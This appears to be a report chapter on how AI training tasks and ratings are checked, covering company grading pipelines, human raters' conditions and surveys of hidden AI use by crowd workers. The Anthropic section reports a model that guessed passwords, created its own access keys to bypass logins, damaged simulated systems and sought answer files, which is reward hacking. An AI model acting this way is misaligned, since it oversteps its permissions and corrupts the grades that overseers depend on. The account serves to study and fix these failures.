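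*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi gave AI an even larger part in creating training tasks for general office work. The team surveyed common professional tasks and used them as starting points for new ones. An agent explored each simulated workplace and wrote new tasks to suit it, with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks facts such as a value in a database or the format of a file, and language models judge the rest.

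The team looked for ambiguous criteria by checking whether one model gave the same verdict each time and whether different models agreed. If a model is asked ten times whether a report is clear and says yes six times, the criterion probably needs rewriting. Agreement is weaker evidence that a criterion is sound, since all the models may misread it in the same way. Models of different strength then attempted the tasks, and a review agent examined their attempts and how the rubric scored them. During training, an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 served as the grader. This keeps the scoring stable, but the earlier version is likely to have the same blind spots as the model it grades.

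### Anthropic's computer-use tasks

The best account of a grading failure inside a closed company comes from Anthropic, which trains its models to operate computers through the screen, with a mouse and keyboard. Before using new environments in training, the company tests them by trying to cheat in them. For the computer-use environments, it used older, less capable Claude models as testers.

Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, staff who read transcripts noticed that some environments favoured destructive actions. A small share of tasks began at a login screen, but the instructions contained no password. The model could succeed by guessing common passwords such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys for itself to get past the login.

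The team then built a separate test from environments that had not shown the problem in training. All of the company's models tried to guess a password in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts Mythos 5.1 also did something more serious to the simulated system. Mythos 5.1 had a cheating rate of about 15% on another test, which looked for behaviour such as searching for answer files.

Anthropic then examined every environment in its computer-use collection and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The model did not necessarily cheat in half of its training, because it may not have used every opening. The company has not published the number of environments. It withdrew the faulty environments from future training runs until it improves them, and added tasks that discourage cheating. Mythos 5.1 had already trained on at least some of the faulty environments.

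According to Anthropic, the tests had missed the openings because the older models could not find certain tricks and because nobody had retested the older environments after the company improved its methods. The company has since found that weaker models discover more of the tricks if they get much more computing time and suitable instructions.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an older model finds a loophole once in 1,000 attempts. If the company tests the environment with 50 attempts, it has a 95% chance of missing the loophole. A newer model that finds it once in 50 attempts will come across it early in training and earn a reward each time. With 3,000 test attempts, the older model would have had a 95% chance of finding it first. More attempts help only with loopholes that the older model can find.

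Staff read hundreds of transcripts across the whole alignment assessment, and AI classifiers screened far more. Claude Opus 4.8 checked training attempts for cases where the model had obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward for it. On a large group of coding environments, it found this in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Unrewarded cheating was much more common. On the environments shared with the most recent models, Opus 4.8 flagged 20% to 28% of each model's attempts for trying to get such answers or tests.

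The low figure is encouraging, but it comes from coding environments, not the computer-use tasks that caused the problem. It also counts only cheats that Opus 4.8 can detect. The grader and the trained model come from the same family, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when they are identified as Claude's.

In long coding tasks, most of the model's attempts early in training mentioned a grader even though the instructions did not. In tasks about values and safety, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involved cheating, but it considers awareness of grading more worrying in the safety tasks because it could undermine oversight.

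Claude Mythos 5 also checked a late draft of the alignment chapter against many of Anthropic's internal discussions. It judged the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two observations by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe those observations.

### People who rate ChatGPT

Real conversations need a different kind of grading, because no database contains the right answer to a request for advice. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation by the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

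A Project Lily reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Reviewers do not see usernames. A filter removes names and addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss personal details.

Reviewers mainly rate the manner of responses. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they mark down flattery, patronising tones, too many emojis and claims of human experience, and flag only obvious factual mistakes. Other people may check the facts elsewhere. A reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, which would make agreement between reviewers hard to interpret.

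A week later, 404 Media published more internal rules. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Evaluators do the rating, and reviewers check the evaluators' work. The rules forbid both groups from using AI. For reviewers, the ban includes the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation, and applies to their feedback and comments as well as their verdicts.

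Reviewers must also catch evaluators who use AI, but they may not use AI detectors because the rules describe all such tools as unreliable. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as many dashes), and work that arrives very fast. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they must not explain their suspicion to the evaluator, who could then hide the signs better.

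Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One said the answer is usually yes, and that the companies dismiss people for it all the time. These are impressions from a few anonymous contractors, so they can't show how common hidden AI use is. Two of the three who described OpenAI's projects knew of dismissals. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they needed a boost and found no joy in the job.

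Checking by impression will also lead to some false accusations. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contractors secretly use AI, and reviewers suspect half of those 1,000 and 2% of the 9,000 honest ones. The reviewers then suspect 500 people correctly and 180 wrongly, so more than a quarter of the suspects are innocent. The company can't calculate this share because it doesn't know who used AI.

Sources disagree about how poor detectors are. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, relies on the detector Pangram, whose makers claim that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000, and adds that independent tests also found very few false alarms. At that rate, 100 comments from each of the 9,000 honest contractors would still produce about 90 false alarms. Johnston also found that Pangram often misses AI text that someone has lightly edited. It also has little text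 to analyze when a contractor asks a chatbot for a rating and types only the number.

### Why the raters may not use AI

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor bans contractors from answering with chatbots because it hires experts for their own expertise and judgement. If a contractor passes the question to a chatbot, the customer pays for a human opinion but gets a chatbot's answer, which it could have produced itself for much less.

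When contractors use AI, their data also loses the independence that made it useful. OpenAI wants Project Lily to make ChatGPT less flattering. If contractors ask ChatGPT which reply is better and it picks the flattering one, their ratings will reinforce the flattery they were meant to reduce. Reviewers who used AI would tend to miss the same mistakes, and contractors who consult the same chatbot would look reliable because their ratings agree.

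The immediate problem is that the chain records an AI's judgement as a person's. Cox connects the dismissals with model collapse, which is a more distant danger because it depends on how much real data remains in the training data.

Anthropic was already openly using AI for a similar purpose in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the company's description of how it trained Claude's character. Claude wrote messages that a user might send, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted a list of character traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model, also called a reward model, on the rankings. People gave no feedback on individual replies, although Willison notes that the method still needed a lot of human work.

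OpenAI has also built AI help into human review. Reviewers using critiques from CriticGPT found serious errors in ChatGPT training data previously rated flawless. The researchers knew which judgements people had made with the critic, so they could compare them with unaided ones, which isn't possible when people hide their AI use. Banning AI use makes sense where the customer wants independent human opinions, but a ban isn't evidence that unaided people are more accurate.

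Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst. They wanted to sabotage the training, but doubted that their choices made much difference among those of hundreds of other raters. They may be right. If other raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, one saboteur among 100 equally busy raters who always picks the worse answer raises the share of wrong choices from 20% to 20.8%.

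Known-answer items, the most common quality test, would quickly expose a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because that person gets every item wrong. They can also catch careless raters, since someone who picks at random gets about half of them wrong. But a contractor who breaks the rule on AI by secretly using a good chatbot may score better than an honest colleague.

### Ratings outside a person's field

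Raters can also follow every rule and still lack the knowledge a task requires. In December 2024, Google changed its instructions for GlobalLogic contractors who evaluated answers from its chatbot Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes both versions. Under the old rule, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new rule was instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the gap in their knowledge. Raters could still skip prompts that were missing a lot of information or contained harmful content requiring a special consent form.

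One contractor objected that skipping had let raters pass an item to somebody better suited to it. Skipping routed items by the person's confidence instead of the AI's. Google answered that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which doesn't require expertise. It added that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

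That reply makes a direct effect on training less likely, but a wrong measurement can still lead a company to prefer the wrong version of a model. Much depends on how Google uses the notes. Suppose a doctor gives a fluent but dangerous medical answer 2 points out of 7, and four laypeople give it 6 for its clear writing. The new rule loses nothing if Google separates the laypeople's scores for style from the doctor's score for content. If Google averages all five scores, the result is 5.2, which mostly hides the doctor's warning.

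Mathematics projects recruit people who know the subject. In *Training large language models on my loved ones’ data*, circe retells the experience of a friend who studied mathematics and worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. circe trains language models on this kind of data but knows the workflow only second-hand.

The worker proposes a question with a single final answer. A model receives the answer and tries to write a solution that leads to it. The worker then marks the first line that fails and writes a correct one, and the model continues from there. A sound solution usually takes up to three or four corrections.

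On the coat problem, the worker would have to mark "4% of 96 is about 4" as the first wrong line. That gives the model more precise information than a low score for the whole solution would.

Other mathematicians on the platform must approve every question and its answer. About half of the tasks are these reviews, which pay $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. If both kinds of task take equal time, the average pay is $37.50 an hour. Checking the question and answer can't reveal whether a worker replaced one wrong step with another on the way to the right result.

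Workers earn nothing for a question that the model solves quickly, so they look for questions it fails. The model may fail a question because it is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key. Reviewers have to tell these cases apart, and they are paid half the hourly rate.

### What outsiders can inspect

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment after pretraining.

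In the part on synthetic data, the provider must state whether it, or somebody on its behalf, used the outputs of another AI model for training, including AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must name any general-purpose models it used that are on the market, and give some information about any others, including its own unreleased ones. It doesn't have to report the use of AI to clean or enrich data. Datasets labelled by people belong under "other sources", where a short description is enough.

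For the coat problem, the form would reveal the name of the drafting model. It would also cover the AI checker if the checker's scores served as rewards in training. If the checker only threw out bad solutions, its work would probably count as cleaning, and the provider could leave it out. The form has no question about the reviewer's error rate or the size of the audit. The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets, such as exactly how companies select their data.

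Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, but it can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

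OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model went on sale in Europe. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed specialised models, some from other companies. These models may write examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI states that it and its vendors also create human-made data for many tasks, and gives one example, in which experienced professionals represented real office work.

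OpenAI also writes that it filtered the data for quality and safety, but it does not describe people checking synthetic items. The summary omits that thousands of contractors rate answers and that some of them review the others' work. OpenAI answered the form's main question about synthetic data by naming the models, and the form has no question about who checked the models' output.

California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013. Johnston criticises it for not requiring companies to disclose the specific steps they take to filter their data, and finds the answers from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI vague. Anthropic mentions "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Anthropic lists human preference data among its data types, but Johnston thinks the document adds nothing to what was widely known about the industry.

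Outsiders can learn more when a developer releases the data itself. Nvidia published a collection of post-training datasets for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from June 2026, along with the reward model it used in human feedback training (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Anyone with the expertise can sample 300 items and look for errors, or give the reward model two solutions to the coat problem and see whether it scores the one with the faulty step higher. They can estimate how many errors remain, but they can't tell whether a person, an AI checker or nobody checked each item unless the data records it.

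## Surveys and interviews on how the checking is done

Datasets rarely record who checked each item, so researchers have asked the people who do the work or looked for traces of AI in what they submit. Most of the evidence comes from academic studies in which scientists pay people online to write text, answer questions or label data. Company raters do similar tasks, sometimes under stricter rules such as OpenAI's ban on AI use, but outsiders know less about them.

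### How often annotators use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks. The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar to summarise a medical abstract, and received 46 different summaries. They then trained a detector on other summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and some written by ChatGPT for the experiment. The detector gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) more than a 50% probability of being AI text, and 15 (33%) more than 98%. The researchers therefore estimated AI use at 33% to 46%, which later authors have rounded to 30% to 40%.

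The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human-written. This supports the estimate, but the sample had only 46 summaries, and the 95% range for the higher figure is 31% to 61%. Workers also had good reason to use AI for this task, because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

The next study used the same task on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, collected 168 summaries without telling workers whether they could use AI. Three ways of counting gave estimates between 33% and 35%. One of them corrects for the detector's own mistakes. If a detector flags a share *q* of all texts, catches a share *s* of the AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, the real share of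 AI texts is

(q − f)/(s − f)

For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 36% of a batch, about 36.5% of the batch is AI text, so the correction hardly matters. But if only 1% of a batch is AI text, the same detector would flag about 6% of it, and about five out of six flagged texts would be human. Detectors are therefore much better at measuring common AI use than rare use.

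The researchers then tested ways to prevent AI use on 720 workers, divided into nine groups. Some groups were asked not to use AI, some faced a hurdle (the abstract was shown as an image, or copying and pasting was disabled), and some had both. The estimated share of AI summaries was 28% in the group with neither, and 16% in the groups that combined a direct request with either hurdle. Asking people only to use their own words had little effect.

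The researchers also asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. They had strong evidence that 31 of them had, because these workers finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of the 31 admitted it.

Preventing AI use may have drawbacks. Summaries that the detector classed as AI text kept more of the abstract's key terms than those it classed as human (40% against 31%), though they were also more alike. Among the summaries it classed as human, those by workers who had been directly asked not to use AI kept fewer key terms than those from the other groups, possibly because some of the better summaries in the other groups had AI help that the detector missed. Blocking copy and paste also prevents researchers from seeing who pasted text, which is a useful sign of AI use.

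*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of the people surveyed said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), a Stanford article about the study, the researchers questioned about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their access to future studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than a tenth said they used it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many of those who never used it thought it would be cheating.

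The 34% is a share of people and includes anyone who asked ChatGPT for help even once, so the share of AI-written answers could be far lower.

### What the chat histories contained

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured the share of submissions made with AI assistance. Of 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study, 425 also shared their Prolific records. The usable records, from 408 workers, covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Whenever a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a Prolific task, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer.

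It found AI help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise over the three years. But 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Both figures are possible because the workers had done about 1,750 submissions each on average. Someone who uses AI on one submission in 1,000 has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. Actual use was less even, and 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

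Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others answered through a list method, which lets people report something they may hesitate to admit without saying so individually. One group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same three plus the statement about AI. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who have used AI. For example, averages of 1.20 and 1.34 would give an estimate of about 14%. The actual result was also 14%, and the difference from 11% could be chance.

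| People or texts studied | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Detector | 33% to 46% of summaries |
| Summaries on Prolific, July 2023 | Detector | 33% to 35% of summaries |
| Prolific users, open-ended questions, by 2024 | Direct question | 34% of people |
| Prolific users, any study, July 2026 | Direct question or list method | 11% or 14% of people |
| Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | Chat histories | 68% of people, 1% of submissions |

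The 11% and 14% look too low. In a follow-up, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those have used it on a study, as the chat histories suggest, about 43% of all respondents have. The workers who donated their histories may have been more active than average, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The list method gave almost the same figure as the direct question, so shame may not be the main reason either. People may forget that they asked ChatGPT a single question two years ago, or not think of it as help.

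The 1% could be wrong in either direction. Three quarters of the 408 workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have, but people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more AI help than the average worker. The lead author alone checked GPT-5.6 Luna's judgements on 100 tasks, with a kappa of 0.76.

For a data chain, the rate of AI help on similar tasks is probably a better guide than the average. Writing a detailed critique of a long answer resembles summarising an abstract, so the higher figures may apply there. Choosing the better of two answers is quicker, but about half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-form answers such as choices and ratings, and Prolific's AI detector screens only written answers. Workers also faced almost no penalty, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment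 decision and where the instructions clearly banned AI.

### What researchers notice in their own data

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had run studies in which online workers wrote free text, including 38 who had collected such data to train machine learning models. Forty-four of the 100 had seen AI use in their data. The table shows the signs they relied on, and each researcher could name several.

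| Sign | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast work | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 14 |
| Formatting symbols left in the text | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known chatbot output | 13 |
| The worker said so | 9 |
| An automatic detector | 5 |

Only a worker's admission is direct evidence of AI use. Leftover formatting symbols are a fairly clear sign, but judgments of style are subjective, and careless workers may finish quickly with or without AI. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that researchers can still reasonably exclude very fast work, since it signals low effort either way.

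Of the 44 researchers, 25 removed the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Six kept them without any special treatment. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and 13 took no action against anyone.

If a model is trained on those six researchers' data, its developers will treat AI answers as human ones. Six people are too few to tell how common this is. The researchers who removed suspect answers may have the same problem on a smaller scale, because any AI answers they missed also stayed in their data unlabeled.

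Forty-one of the 44 had expected AI use, and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or questions that test attention. Of the ten who expected it but took no precautions, five were unsure what would help.

The 44% figure doesn't measure how many answers came from AI, because a researcher who found one AI answer among 1,000 counts the same as one who found 900. If 1% of answers came from AI, a study with 60 independent answers would have a 45% chance of containing at least one, so the figure is compatible with rare use. It is also compatible with frequent use that many researchers missed. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen AI use, a higher share than among those with one or two years. The more experienced researchers may be better at spotting it, or they may have run more studies.

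Some researchers will also have mistaken human answers for AI ones. Others may have seen no AI use because they had successfully prevented it. Researchers who worry about the problem were also probably more likely to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about it, as Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer parts of the questionnaire.

Of the 120 respondents who answered a question about acceptable uses of AI by workers, 14 said there were none. About half accepted it for some purposes, such as polishing language, and ten of them mentioned people checking AI drafts. Banning AI makes little sense when the job is to check its drafts, but the project still has to know which parts the person contributed.

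### Pay and time limits

Surveys of data workers give some idea of the conditions in which company raters check items. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, announced *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* that September. The report, produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

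The researchers found respondents through social media and worker networks. The percentages may not hold for data workers in general, because people with complaints may have been more likely to answer and the union is trying to organise these workers. The survey asked about experiences and opinions but did not test anyone's accuracy, so any effect on the data is an inference.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who waits another eight without pay earns about $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

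The measurements don't clearly show that poorly paid people check less carefully or are more likely to turn to a chatbot. In the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve overall results. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in better-paid submissions, even after accounting for the submissions' length. Both studies looked at people who take short tasks on Prolific, so the results may not apply to people who depend on rating work to pay the rent.

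The evidence that time limits are a problem is stronger. About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those respondents thought that time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to judge whether a video broke the rules, although the video could last three hours. If the worker took ten minutes, the company paid for five. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

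In 2026, a communications expert whom the news site bianet calls Victoria worked as a contractor rating AI output for a leading AI company through a recruitment platform. The client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of workers tripled. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks.

With a limit like this, a reviewer of the coat problem would probably accept the solution after checking only the final answer. Experiments support part of this inference. The pathology experts who estimated tumour cells relied more on the AI's figure under time pressure.

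More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time limit was too short. This may protect the data if the next person has more time or skill, but if they have the same limit, the longest tasks may end up with whoever is most willing to guess.

### Unclear standards and thin training

Only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer stated clearly how they had to perform to keep their job. Half found the standards somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some learned that a task had failed but not why. Victoria told bianet that the grading rules kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

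Changing rules could make careful reviewers look unreliable. If the rubric allows early rounding on Monday and forbids it on Tuesday, two reviewers who follow it exactly on different days will grade the coat problem differently, and an audit may blame one of them for the disagreement. Unclear instructions may also lead to hidden AI use. Zulkey reports that many of the Prolific users who admitted to it said they used AI when they found the instructions unclear.

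A wrong grade can go uncorrected even when the rules are clear. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by someone without that expertise. Managers often preferred to have workers raise their averages by doing more good tasks rather than examine their appeals, so the wrong grades stay in the data.

Fear of losing work may add to this problem. Thirty-one per cent of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. In Victoria's project, people worried that one poorly rated task could end their contract. If a company rates reviewers by how often they agree with colleagues, and four of five accept the coat solution, the fifth lowers her score by catching the mistake. She may not report the next one. None of these surveys measured how often this happens.

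The summary of *Ghost Workers* states that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. In the detailed answers, nearly half said this happened at least several times a week (20% several times a day and 26% several times a week), but 37% said only that it happened at least once a month. Those answers add up to 83%, and the 87% seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never".

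An untrained reviewer may not recognise an error even with more time. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy from people who had almost no training and whose written guidelines did not cover many of the AI answers they had to rate.

Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic who worked on Google's models, said in an interview that supervisors told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini" instead of doing their own research. He said the aim was to finish in five minutes and collect as many ratings as possible.

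This is one rater's account, and the extent of the practice is unknown. If it is accurate, Gemini's own answers could become the standard for judging Gemini. For example, a rater who asks Gemini whether a supplement treats an illness may confirm an answer in which Gemini recommended that supplement. OpenAI's contractors forbid this practice, and a rater there could lose the job for it. Studies that look for secret AI use among workers would miss cases where the employer requires it.

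### Projects that end without warning

The raters in the Google DeepMind experiment became more accurate with practice, and that gain is lost when projects are short. The median respondent in the union's survey had been with their employer for one year.

A consultant whom bianet calls Deniz had worked on one project for the Russian technology company Yandex for two years when an email told his team of 30 that the project was over. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes retells a documentary interview with a woman with a PhD who found work through Mercor at $55 an hour. Her project ended after two weeks.

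In Deniz's case, the company lost a team that knew the task and trusted its leaders. But a project that ends because it has enough data loses nothing. None of these accounts describes how good the data was.

### How companies and workers see it

Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). Psychiatry specialists can earn up to $350 an hour, and generalists who look for errors in AI search results receive $50.

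Mercor's average and the union's median of $15 can both be accurate, because they describe different parts of the industry and a few very high rates raise an average but not a median. The difference matters for checking, because an expert paid $105 an hour may know enough to find a subtle medical error, while many of the people in the union's survey rated whatever appeared on their screens. Expertise doesn't remove the other problems, though, since Victoria and the woman with the PhD were both highly qualified and still faced them.

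Mercor requires its experts to install time-tracking software to make sure they do the work themselves. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a spokeswoman said the software also keeps contractors from using AI to critique AI, which the company has caught some of them doing. The software would probably miss a contractor who asks a chatbot on a phone. It also puts honest workers' privacy at risk. Mercor faces lawsuits over a security breach that, bianet reports, gave outsiders access to screenshots of workers' computers.

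Mercor's spokeswoman also said many experts feel responsible for giving the models accurate knowledge. Some workers agree. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on this work, told CBS News that she enjoys seeing the models improve, as she would with a student. Mike Prokop, an anaesthesiologist, wants experts to teach AI to reason so that it doesn't present false claims as facts. Brett Brosseit, a lawyer, expects that understanding AI will help him as his profession changes.

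The union surveyed less well-paid workers, many of whom wanted to keep their jobs if conditions improved, because they could work from home and choose their hours. A third had a disability, and others cared for children. More than half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own.

These motives could affect the quality of the checking. A reviewer who wants a medical chatbot to be right has a reason to look for errors that no known-answer item covers, and she may be one of the honest guards Hurwicz's argument relies on. But some companies' pay rules can penalize extra checking. Under the rule the Telus worker described, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns half as much per hour as one who stops on time.
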